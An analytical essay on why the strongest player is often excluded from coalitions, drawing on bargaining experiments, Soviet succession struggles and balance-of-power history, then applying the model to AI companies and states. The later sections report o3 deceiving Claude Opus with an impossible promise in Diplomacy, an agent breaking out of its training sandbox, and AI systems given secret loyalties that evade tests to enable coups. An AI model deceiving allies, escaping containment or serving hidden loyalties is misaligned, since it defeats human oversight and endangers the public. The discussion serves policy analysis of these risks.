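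The strongest player was not always excluded, even in the early work. Vinacke (1963), in *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition*, had 40 trios compete against one another as teams. The members of each trio had different numbers of votes. Half of any winnings was divided in proportion to those votes, and the members voted on how to share the rest. Most of the trios formed three-member alliances in more than half of their games. In the earlier board game, only 2 of 30 male trios had ever formed one. Having a rival team gave the members a reason to cooperate, although the guaranteed half of the winnings also left them less to fight over.

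### The modern replication

Many of the older experiments used small samples or imaginary money, and in some the experimenter carried offers between players by hand. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, repeated the test with real payments and automated bargaining, and registered their plans in advance.

Participants played landowners with 4, 3 and 2 acres. A developer would pay a fixed €100,000 for 5 or more acres, so any two owners could make the sale. Each owner sent one other owner an offer proposing how to split the money. All three then saw the offers and each picked one. A deal took effect if two owners picked the same offer.

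| Setting | Trios | 3 and 2 ally | 4 and 2 ally | 4 and 3 ally | Effect size (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 52 | 67% | 29% | 4% | 0.78 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market | 80 | 65% | 28% | 8% | 0.72 |

The effect size w measures how far the results depart from an even division among the three possible pairs, and a value of 0.5 or more is conventionally considered large. The owner of 4 acres was in 33% of the deals in the laboratory and 35% online, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Wissink and colleagues give 19% and 15% in their discussion, but their own counts do not support those figures.

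Two of the three explanations they considered are confusion and conspiracy. In the first, strong players mistake their larger resources for bargaining power and fail to seek allies in time. In the second, weak players combine to cancel out an unfair advantage. Both explanations fit the board game, where the strongest player wins if nobody allies, better than the land sale, where no owner can sell alone.

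Wissink and colleagues favour a third explanation, based on the belief that rewards should match contributions. The owner of 2 acres contributes 40% of the land in a deal with the 3 but only 33% in a deal with the 4. The owner of 3 acres contributes 60% in a deal with the 2 but only 43% in a deal with the 4. If everyone expects shares in these proportions, the 3 and the 2 prefer to deal with each other.

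People's opening offers fit this account, although they did not follow the proportions exactly. In the laboratory, the owner of 4 acres claimed an average of 60% of the money, the owner of 3 claimed 57% and the owner of 2 claimed 42%. The owner of 2 acres sent the opening offer to the owner of 3 in 55 of 61 cases. Wissink and colleagues also asked 320 people to imagine negotiating for political parties with 3, 2 and 2 seats. Those who represented a small party expected the large party to claim 62% in its opening offer and the other small party to claim 53%.

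Strong players seem to claim shares proportional to their strength because they hope to get more, not simply because they overlook equal shares. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *What causes the strength-is-weakness effect in coalition formation*, tried to make equal shares more prominent, for example by starting people in a weak position and letting them switch to the strong one, but the effect persisted.

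### Fear or price

Nobody in the land sale has to fear a stronger partner, because the two owners have already agreed on the split and no later vote can change it. The replication therefore shows a preference for cheaper partners, and perhaps for more equal ones, but not a fear of domination. If the owners could purge one another, that fear would keep the others from purging the strongest, just as it keeps the 3 and the 4 from purging the 5.

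A strong player can sometimes get into a deal by asking for less. In the two groups of landowners combined, the 4 got into 20 of 32 deals when its opening offer was more attractive than the 3's, and into 17 of 72 when it was less attractive. When the offers were equal, the 4 got into only 8 of 28, so expectations mattered as well as terms. The 2 and the 3 had usually approached each other before they saw the 4's offer.

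When the split was binding, the strong player in Wuhan could make a similar offer. It gave its partner about a third of the prize, as much as a weak player would have got in a coalition of the three weak players, and it was almost always in the winning coalition. It also had a bargaining advantage that the owner of 4 acres lacked, because it could win with any one of three partners, while a weak player who rejected it needed both of the other weak players. In the land sale, every owner could partner with either of the other two, so the extra acres gave the owner of 4 no better alternatives. When the split was decided later, the player with 9 votes could still offer a good share, but it couldn't commit to paying it.

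How players acquire their resources matters too. *Strength‐is‐weakness* (2023) reports three experiments in which a total of 915 trios held 4, 3 and 2 units and bargained over a fixed payoff. The strongest player joined more coalitions when the players had earned their resources, whether or not the payoff was linked to those resources, than when chance had assigned them. The elimination model does not allow for this difference, because in that model a player with 10 units of power is equally dangerous to its partners whether it earned them or received them by luck.

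## Does it happen in real struggles for power?

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Soviet Politburo, which they represent as five players with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Stalin has a power of 20. In the model, all five players keep their places while he is alive, but after he dies, the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 remove the player with a power of 10. Stalin died in March 1953, and less than four months later his colleagues arrested Lavrentii Beria, who ran the political police.

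### Five players and a death

The five contenders have 42 units between them, so a coalition needs more than 21 to win. The strongest contender has 20, so it can't win alone, but it outweighs any three of the others, who have at most 19 together. If one of the others is removed, the strongest can then remove the remaining three, so nobody will help it with a first purge.

The other four contenders have 22 units between them, just enough to remove the one with 20. They can't do it without the contender with 10, which refuses because the three with 3, 4 and 5 would then remove it. All five therefore stay.

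The 10 and the 20 thus protect each other. When the 20 dies, the 10's share falls from 24% to zero, while the 5's rises from 12% to 42%, the 4's from 10% to 33% and the 3's from 7% to 25%. If Beria was the 10, he had more to lose from Stalin's death than anyone else in the leadership. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a study of power struggles among Communist leaders, reports that Molotov, one of Stalin's oldest associates, later claimed Beria had hinted at having killed Stalin. If Beria did kill him, he removed his own protection.

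The model explains the calm before Stalin's death only if he held between 46% and 50% of all the power. With just under 19 units, he and the members with 10, 5 and 4 units could safely have dropped the member with 3. With more than 22, he would have ruled alone. His last months suggest that he held more than 50%. In October 1952 he replaced the Politburo with a 25-member Presidium, and the other leaders did not know how he had chosen its members. He left Molotov and another veteran, Anastas Mikoyan, out of the inner bureau. Historians agree that he meant to liquidate the older leaders, so they probably survived because he died rather than because he needed them.

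The prediction for the months after his death depends less on the exact numbers, because it holds for any fourth player who is stronger than the player with power 5 but lacks a majority.

### Why Beria fell

After Stalin's death, Georgii Malenkov became premier and Beria took over the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which now included the political police. Beria courted his colleagues. He released Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of another leader's dead brother and suggested that the government build country houses for the elite. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that if he didn't call for a day, Beria would telephone to ask why. Beria also forbade torture and proposed letting citizens choose where to live.

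The reforms were popular, which made his position worse because the other leaders feared that popularity would strengthen him further. Like the offers that the 10 might make to the 3, his favours did not remove what his colleagues feared, since he would still command the police after they had accepted them.

*Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* finds that Beria's control of the police, with its armed men, files and listening devices, was the main reason the others united against him. Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, told the party's Central Committee that the Presidium had seized recordings of five of its members from Beria. Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping, and in 1957 Malenkov and Khrushchev acknowledged that nobody had been listening at Malenkov's home. No reliable evidence shows that Beria was planning a coup. The elimination model would still predict that the others would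 unite against him, because weaker players act on what the strongest could do to them, whatever it intends.

There are other explanations:

- **Policy.** In a common account, Beria fell because he wanted a radically liberal solution to the crisis in East Germany. The historians Mark Kramer and Aleksei Filitov reject it. Archival documents show that his position was close to Molotov's, and the charge gave the leadership a scapegoat for the riots there.
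- **Grudges.** Molotov, Bulganin and two other members of the Presidium believed that Beria had used compromising material against them in the past. Marshal Zhukov, who helped arrest him, said that Beria had once tried to have him arrested. The model leaves out revenge.
- **Silencing a witness.** The historian Vladimir Naumov argues that Beria knew too much about the plotters, who wanted to avoid a thorough investigation of his crimes because it would have revealed their own part in them.

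Fear of a later purge and fear of exposure would each have led to Beria's arrest. Once he was in a military bunker without his police, he could no longer purge anyone. His colleagues still refused to let him address the Central Committee, although the party's rules entitled him to be present, and a special court condemned him to death. Naumov's explanation, fear of exposure, fits that refusal better than the model's, fear of a later purge.

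The method of the arrest doesn't match the model's open voting. Khrushchev believed that Beria would order his guards to arrest the others as soon as anyone raised the question, so the plotters worked in secret and hid army officers near the meeting room. One marshal had already refused the job. Malenkov later said of himself and Khrushchev, "We were without power or means in this regard." If he was right, the civilians did not have more power than Beria on their own, and the model would have to count the army as another player that could claim the prize and threaten its partners.

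The survivors did not stay together, although the 3, the 4 and the 5 would in the model. By 1957 Khrushchev had driven Malenkov, Molotov and several of their allies out of the leadership. In March 1953 he had held a weaker formal position than any of his main rivals, but he became the party's first secretary that September. A defender of the model could say that his growing power changed which group was stable. That is a fair reply, but it explains the purge only after the fact.

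### Allies who were next

The struggle after Lenin died in 1924 lasted longer. According to the economists Polborn and Polborn, seven men shared the leadership and Trotsky was the apparent heir. Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev to stop him. In 1925 and 1926 Stalin broke with both and removed them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out of the fight. Stalin then expelled Trotsky, and by 1930 he had turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky as well. By 1940 the other six were dead, most of them on his orders.

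The summary leaves out one attempt to resist, the United Opposition, in which Trotsky joined Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1926. Stalin and his new partners defeated it.

The alliance against Trotsky looks like three weaker players removing the strongest, but the basic model rules out the later purges. In the model, purges end after one round, because anyone who expected to be purged in a second round would have refused to take part in the first. By this logic, Zinoviev and Kamenev should have stayed with Trotsky. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky had even more reason to hold back, since they had just watched Stalin discard two allies.

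One explanation is that Kamenev and Zinoviev misjudged Stalin. Suppose Kamenev, Zinoviev, Stalin and Trotsky had powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The first three can safely remove Trotsky if power stays fixed. But if Stalin's power later grows from 5 to 8 because he fills the party's offices with his supporters, he outweighs the other two combined. If they had foreseen that, they would have kept Trotsky to contain Stalin. Polborn and Polborn note that in 1924 few observers would have picked Stalin as the most powerful member of the Politburo.

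Another explanation they offer is that the allies foresaw the danger but gambled because the outcome of each fight was uncertain. Impatient players would also have joined for a few good years. The order of the purges fits all three explanations, though they differ on what Zinoviev and Kamenev believed in 1924.

The Second Triumvirate in Rome, which Polborn and Polborn also discuss, broke down at an earlier stage. Mark Antony and Octavian were about equally strong, and Lepidus was clearly the weakest. Under the basic rules, Lepidus should have been safe, because whichever of the other two was weaker would need him. But in 36 BC Octavian moved against Lepidus, Antony did not intervene, and Octavian later defeated Antony.

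The protection of the weakest player depends on the middle player knowing that he is the middle player. If Antony thought he was slightly stronger than Octavian, he had no reason to defend Lepidus, since he could expect to beat Octavian afterwards. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's power exactly, but two nearly equal rivals can easily disagree about which of them is stronger.

### Who was the strongest?

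The model needs a number for each player's power before the struggle starts. For the Kremlin, historians have only ranks, and they can rank the same people in more than one way.

Malenkov was formally in charge in 1953, and most of the plotters worried above all about where he stood. If he was the strongest player, then Beria's fall is not a case of the strongest player being excluded, because Malenkov joined the winning side. Beria was the strongest only if his police files and guards gave him more power than Malenkov had as premier. That is a reasonable judgement, but it draws on the fear that Beria's colleagues described after they had removed him, when they needed to justify what they had done.

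The same problem arises with the Soviet leadership struggle of the 1920s. If Trotsky was the strongest contender, the others did exclude the strongest, but if Stalin was already the strongest because he controlled appointments, the strongest contender won and there was no paradox.

Researchers who already know who won may be tempted to choose a ranking of the contenders' power that fits the outcome. The experimenters in Wuhan and Hawaii avoided this problem because they assigned the votes.

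Choosing cases by their outcome is a further difficulty. Even in the model, the strongest of four players is left out in only about a fifth of cases if every division of power is equally likely. Beria's fall can show that colleagues sometimes unite against the man they fear most, but not that they do so exactly when the model's conditions hold. To test that, a researcher would have to rank the contenders in many successions, including those in which the strongest took over, using evidence that predates the outcome.

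### Leaving the risk to others

Among players with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, the three weaker ones must all join together to outweigh the strongest. A larger group can often win without some of its members. If taking part is dangerous, each member would prefer that others run the risk, and when enough of them think this way, nobody acts.

The model's assumptions remove this temptation. Players lose nothing by voting against the strongest player, and anyone the winners leave out loses everything, so players are better off in the coalition.

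The men who moved against Beria behaved more cautiously. When Khrushchev sounded out Kliment Voroshilov, one of the old guard, Voroshilov praised Beria so loudly that Khrushchev kept the plan to himself. By Khrushchev's account, Lazar Kaganovich asked who else was involved and agreed once he heard that a majority was, though Kaganovich denied having asked. Mikoyan had reservations about the arrest, and Molotov and Khrushchev both claimed that he spoke against removing Beria. All three kept their places in the leadership afterwards despite holding back.

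How much power a dictator's colleagues hold may therefore be a poor guide to whether they can use it together. In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, Kaire (2022) disputes the assumption that elites coordinate more easily when a dictator shares more power with them. Kaire argues that elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence even where power sharing is widespread.

This weakens the rule that a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. The contenders with powers 3, 4 and 5 have a combined power of 12, only 2 more than the contender with power 10, so they lose their advantage if hesitation and mistrust waste a sixth of their strength.

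### States against the strongest state

Researchers can measure a state's strength without knowing who won, by counting its soldiers, ships and industrial output. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states tend to join others against the strongest state (balancing) or side with it (bandwagoning).

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from outside modern Europe, including Assyria from 900 to 600 BCE, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. The editors counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. They counted allying with such a state against a local rival as bandwagoning.

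These cases repeatedly ended in hegemony, in which one state dominates most of the system. All nine contributors also co-wrote an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations.

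That is a serious problem for the view that weaker states always combine against a leader. The elimination model makes a narrower claim. The strongest player rules alone if it outweighs all the others combined, and it keeps its place if the others can't trust one another. Some of the obstacles that Kaufman and colleagues list are of this kind. Efforts to check one would-be hegemon can clear the way for another, so a state may sensibly side with a strong but distant power against a slightly weaker neighbour. In the same way, players with 2 and 4 units of power won't join a player with 7 to remove one with 8.

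Other obstacles count against the model. Checking a hegemon benefits every threatened state, even those that do nothing, so each has a reason to leave it to the states on the front line. States are also often unsure which rival is the real danger. The political scientist Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, emphasises that a rising power can offer individual states rewards for standing aside. In the model a weak player refuses such an offer because it expects to be the next victim. A state that accepts either doesn't look that far ahead or cares more about the immediate gain.

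Europe's record is different, partly because new powers kept entering from its edges. The historian Ludwig Dehio credited the survival of the European balance of power to newcomers such as Russia and the United States. The model allows for this effect. A player with 13 units facing players with 3, 4 and 5 has a majority and takes everything. If a newcomer with 1.5 units arrives, the strongest player has less than half the total and can't remove anyone without help. Nobody will help, because it would dominate any smaller group. All five stay, and the strongest player gets 49% of the prize.

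Whether states unite against the strongest also depends on the kind of power it holds. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances over the last five centuries. States often formed coalitions against the leading power within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. When sea power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it.

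Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. They use this to explain why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War despite its unmatched strength, which had puzzled many scholars. Weak players in the Wuhan experiment similarly distinguished between a strong partner who needed their consent and one who could take the whole prize. The elimination model represents each player's power with a single number, so it treats a fleet that protects trade and an army on the border as equally dangerous if their power is the same.

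## What does it imply for a faction that leads in AI?

The contenders in AI could be states, companies, or groups of people inside one government or company, and power means something different for each. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a nation's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them on. A company also draws power from money, customers and the favour of its government. A faction inside a government gets its power mostly from the soldiers and officials who obey it.

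Hendrycks and colleagues reason from nuclear deterrence, and Acemoglu and colleagues had juntas and politburos in mind. Applying the elimination model to AI is therefore an inference. The calculations below illustrate the model's logic but don't predict what any real contender will do.

The assumption that players cannot make binding promises applies easily to states. Hendrycks and colleagues start from an international system with no central authority, where each state has to look after its own security, so nobody can enforce a leading state's promises. But under majority rule, weaker players can safely exclude the strongest only if there are at least four players. If the contest is only between the United States and China, the stronger one takes everything under the basic rules. The paradox of power therefore requires other states, or companies, with enough power to affect the outcome.

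### Is the leader short of a majority?

Leads in AI are short when measured in time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic, so he had a reason to describe the race as close.

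The share of power that a lead in months gives a company depends on how fast power grows. Suppose every company's power grows at the same steady rate, so that a company two months behind has the power the leader had two months ago. The leader has 10 units of power, two American rivals are two and four months behind, and a Chinese company is nine months behind. The table applies the basic rules to these four companies.

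| Growth in power per month | Powers, from last to first | Who rules | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2, 6.8, 8.3 and 10 | The three followers | Nothing |
| 20% | 1.9, 4.8, 6.9 and 10 | The leader and its American rivals | 46% |
| 30% | 0.9, 3.5, 5.9 and 10 | All four | 49% |
| 40% | 0.5, 2.6, 5.1 and 10 | The leader alone | Everything |

The gaps in time are the same in every row. When growth is slow, the followers are close enough to one another to form a stable trio. Once growth exceeds about 19% a month, the nearest rival outweighs the other two followers combined, and those two need the leader to contain it. Above about 31%, the leader has a majority. So people who agree on how far ahead the leader is can still disagree about whether it will pull away if they expect different growth rates.

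Those who expect fast growth have some support. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the only nation with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all thinking tasks, might be as overwhelming to other nations as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

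But the table assumes that power grows in step with AI, which is doubtful for states. Armies, territory and industry don't grow by 10% a month, and until AI can substitute for them, a state's total power changes much more slowly than its models improve. That puts the leading state nearer the top row, where a lead in AI is worth least.

### The closing window

A leader that grows faster than its rivals can escape the losing range. If a leader with 10 units grows by 10% a month while the players with 3, 4 and 5 units don't grow, it has 11 after one month and 12.1 after two, which is a majority. If the others grow by 5% a month, the leader needs about four months to reach a majority. If everyone grows at the same rate, it never does.

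This therefore gives the followers a reason to act early and the leader a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the mere pursuit of a decisive weapon could tempt rivals to act before they lose the chance. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

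Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. These examples show that leaders consider preventive action, but they also suggest that a closing window of opportunity is often not enough to make them act. In both cases the stronger side considered striking a weaker one that was catching up, whereas the danger to an AI leader comes from those behind it.

### When AI replaces followers

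The elimination model treats each faction as one player, although a faction's power usually comes from people who can refuse orders. The plotters against Beria needed army officers, and one marshal turned them down.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Heads of government or military commanders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People who run AI projects could give their systems secret loyalties that security tests miss and that affect behavior only once the systems are in use. A few insiders might also have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy. No past coup has worked this way, so their case rests on reasoning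 about systems more capable than people.

If AI made soldiers and officials less important, the players' powers in the elimination model would change even if nobody recruited a new supporter. Suppose the rivals with 3, 4 and 5 units draw all their power from the soldiers and officials they command. If AI makes those people just over a sixth less important, the rivals' combined power falls from 12 to below the leader's 10, which gives the leader a majority with no increase in its own power.

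Obedient AI systems would also make a coalition's power easier to use. The rivals might lose some of their 12 units to hesitation and mistrust, but a faction that relied on AI systems would not have to persuade anyone to take the risk. That would help plotters as well as leaders, so it matters who gets such systems first.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their most capable models with several independent groups, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would make it harder for one player to gain power suddenly or without others noticing.

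### Could the others hold together?

Growth also makes the followers more dangerous to one another. Once the factions with 3, 4 and 5 units have removed the one with 10, the faction with 5 is the leader. If it grows by 10% a month while the other two stand still, it has 7.3 units after four months, more than their combined 7.

If the 3 and the 4 foresee this, both of their options are poor, because the 10 would dominate them after two months and the 5 would do so after four. Removing the 10 makes sense for them only if they can limit the 5 afterwards or value two more months in power highly enough. So rivals that shut out a leader in AI would need a way to stop the next leader.

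Secret loyalties add to the problem. With just over 2 hidden units of power, the 5 could remove the 3 and the 4 once the 10 had gone. If the 3 and the 4 can't rule this out, they are safer keeping the 10 to contain the 5. Secrecy among the weaker players therefore protects the leader, even though it makes every player harder to trust.

The followers also have to anticipate the next purge, which people often fail to do in experiments. Language models can fail in the same way. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Duffy 2025) describes matches of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, between language models. In one match, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, and OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition to stop it. o3 won over Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, which the game didn't allow. Once the coalition had stopped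 Gemini, o3 eliminated Opus and won.

The models united against the leader, but any sensible player attacks someone who is about to win. In the elimination model, weaker players attack the strongest because they can be safe together afterwards, and Opus wasn't safe. Opus resembled the participants in Hawaii who accepted a pair with a stronger partner and then lost everything. A single match is weak evidence about how AI agents would behave with real power at stake.

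### Can anyone be eliminated?

Rival companies can't lawfully eliminate one another, and a company that loses a contest usually keeps its staff, chips and customers. This is closer to the version of the model in which losers keep their power and their say in decisions. Courts also enforce contracts between companies, so a leader can win allies with promises they can rely on. The paradox of power should therefore be weaker among companies than among factions in a dictatorship.

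A government can close a company, nationalise it or take over its AI models. If the government counts as a player, it is more powerful than every company in its territory, and a leading company's place in the ruling coalition depends on what the government wants. Extending its lead over other companies would not change that unless the company's AI could replace the police and soldiers who enforce the government's orders.

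No coalition of states can remove a nuclear-armed state from world politics without risking its own destruction, however large its majority in other kinds of power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also let it defeat those deterrents, for instance by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by stopping missiles in flight.

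Only a strategic monopoly comes close to domination in the elimination model. If a leader can achieve one, it gets a large advantage that the model leaves out. A nuclear-armed leader can't be eliminated before the breakthrough and can eliminate anyone after it. The followers can hold a clear majority of other kinds of power and still have no chance to use it.

The model fits best inside a government or a company, where people can dismiss, arrest or jail one another and those who are purged usually stay out. Replacing human followers with AI would also matter most there.

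### Sabotage as deterrence

Rivals that can't eliminate a leading state might still stop its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project, through anything from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Because each AI power can do this to the others, none dares to make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

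MAIM predicts resistance to the leader in cases where the elimination model doesn't. In that model, the players with 3, 4 and 5 units need a majority to remove the player with 10, and they need to trust one another afterwards. A single rival with good hackers can ruin a training run without either. Rivals also have a motive that the model leaves out, since a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, even if it had intended to share the benefits fairly.

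The penalty is milder, however, because the saboteurs take away the leader's project but leave the leader in place, with the scientists and weapons it needs to start again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, although it might delay the most advanced systems. The paper also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper still considers deterrence a promising strategy, partly because rivals who deter one another slow down together instead of racing.

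Some forecasts suggest that a single act of sabotage might achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) discusses Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Saboteurs who ruined a six-week training run but left the researchers and data centres alone might gain about as little. To achieve more, they would have to strike repeatedly or do much more damage, and either would make escalation more likely.

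### Would current proposals count as commitment?

A leader that fears its rivals could accept limits on its power. In theory, these limits protect the leader only if others can verify them and the leader can't undo them later. Several AI companies proposed limits on themselves in the autumn of 2026.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that if the price of superintelligence were people losing control of their future, they would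 choose not to build it at all. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. He explains that the score reflects only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay below the limit while gaining capability in the later stage, much as the 10 might claim to have disarmed while keeping a hidden reserve.

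Anthropic's proposals put more weight on verification. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors, and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also proposes a law that would require audits and stop companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait.

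In September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

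| Step | Can rivals check it? | Can the promiser back out? | Commitment in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | Nobody is named to do so | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Partly | It ends in January | No |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Yes, through the evaluators | Yes | Only half: visible but not binding |
| White House accord | Through audits | Yes | No |
| A law with a waiting period | Yes, through audits | Only if the law changes | Yes, among American companies |
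| US-China incident hotline | It sets no limit | Yes | No |

A law comes closest because it brings in an outside enforcer, which the basic model rules out. But it would bind companies to a pace without settling how a winner treats everyone else. None of these proposals contains a promise like the one the 10 can't make to the 3, that it won't remove the 3 once the others are gone.

Limits that apply equally to everyone also leave the balance of power unchanged. If players with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units all grow more slowly, they keep the same proportions, and the three weaker ones can still remove the strongest. Amodei presents this as a benefit, since coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing the companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. An equal slowdown benefits the followers by keeping the leader from ever reaching 12, their combined strength. A leader just below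 that point would gain the least from signing.

The leading faction might still sign an agreement. If uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, the leader gains from a general slowdown even if its rank stays the same. Altman and Brockman argue partly on these grounds. The elimination model omits this motive because its players care only about their own share of the prize, and the prize is never in danger.

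A leader that slowed down alone would have to do so for a long time to change its position. If the faction with power 10 stood still while the others grew by 10% a month, the faction with power 5 would need more than seven months to overtake it. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of its training sandbox, and the company described the pause as "a real competitive cost". But pauses of a few weeks are too short to move a leader out of the losing range.

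### China and the second-placed player

The proposals are weakest between states, where no law binds both sides. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If this is read as an offer to China, the leader is asking the follower to accept limits while saying it intends to stay ahead.

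Lifland would reverse the order. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. In the model, a pause is a poor signal if the leader can end it at will, but a pause that shrank the leader's advantage would require a sacrifice and be harder to fake.

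A leader could also share power with the runner-up, whose strength can keep smaller players from uniting against the leader. By that logic, export controls that weaken China could deprive the United States of the rival that makes it useful to everyone else. This inference is fragile because it assumes smaller AI powers would join a weakened China against the United States, and many of them are American allies. Amodei's argument for the controls concerns who should have the most powerful AI, which is outside the model's scope.

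OpenAI says its goal is a balance of power in which no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest. This goal demands more than a self-enforcing coalition. When factions with power 3, 4 and 5 rule together, none of them can dominate the other two, but together they have shut out the faction with power 10. A few companies or states could likewise keep one another in check and still control everyone else.

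The leader may not need to be in front to achieve its own aims. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. He acknowledges that this works best from first place, that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby pushes others to race towards superintelligence too, and that it could set an example from second place. The elimination model adds a self-interested reason to consider second place, because in a group of four near equals the strongest loses everything and the runner-up takes the largest share.
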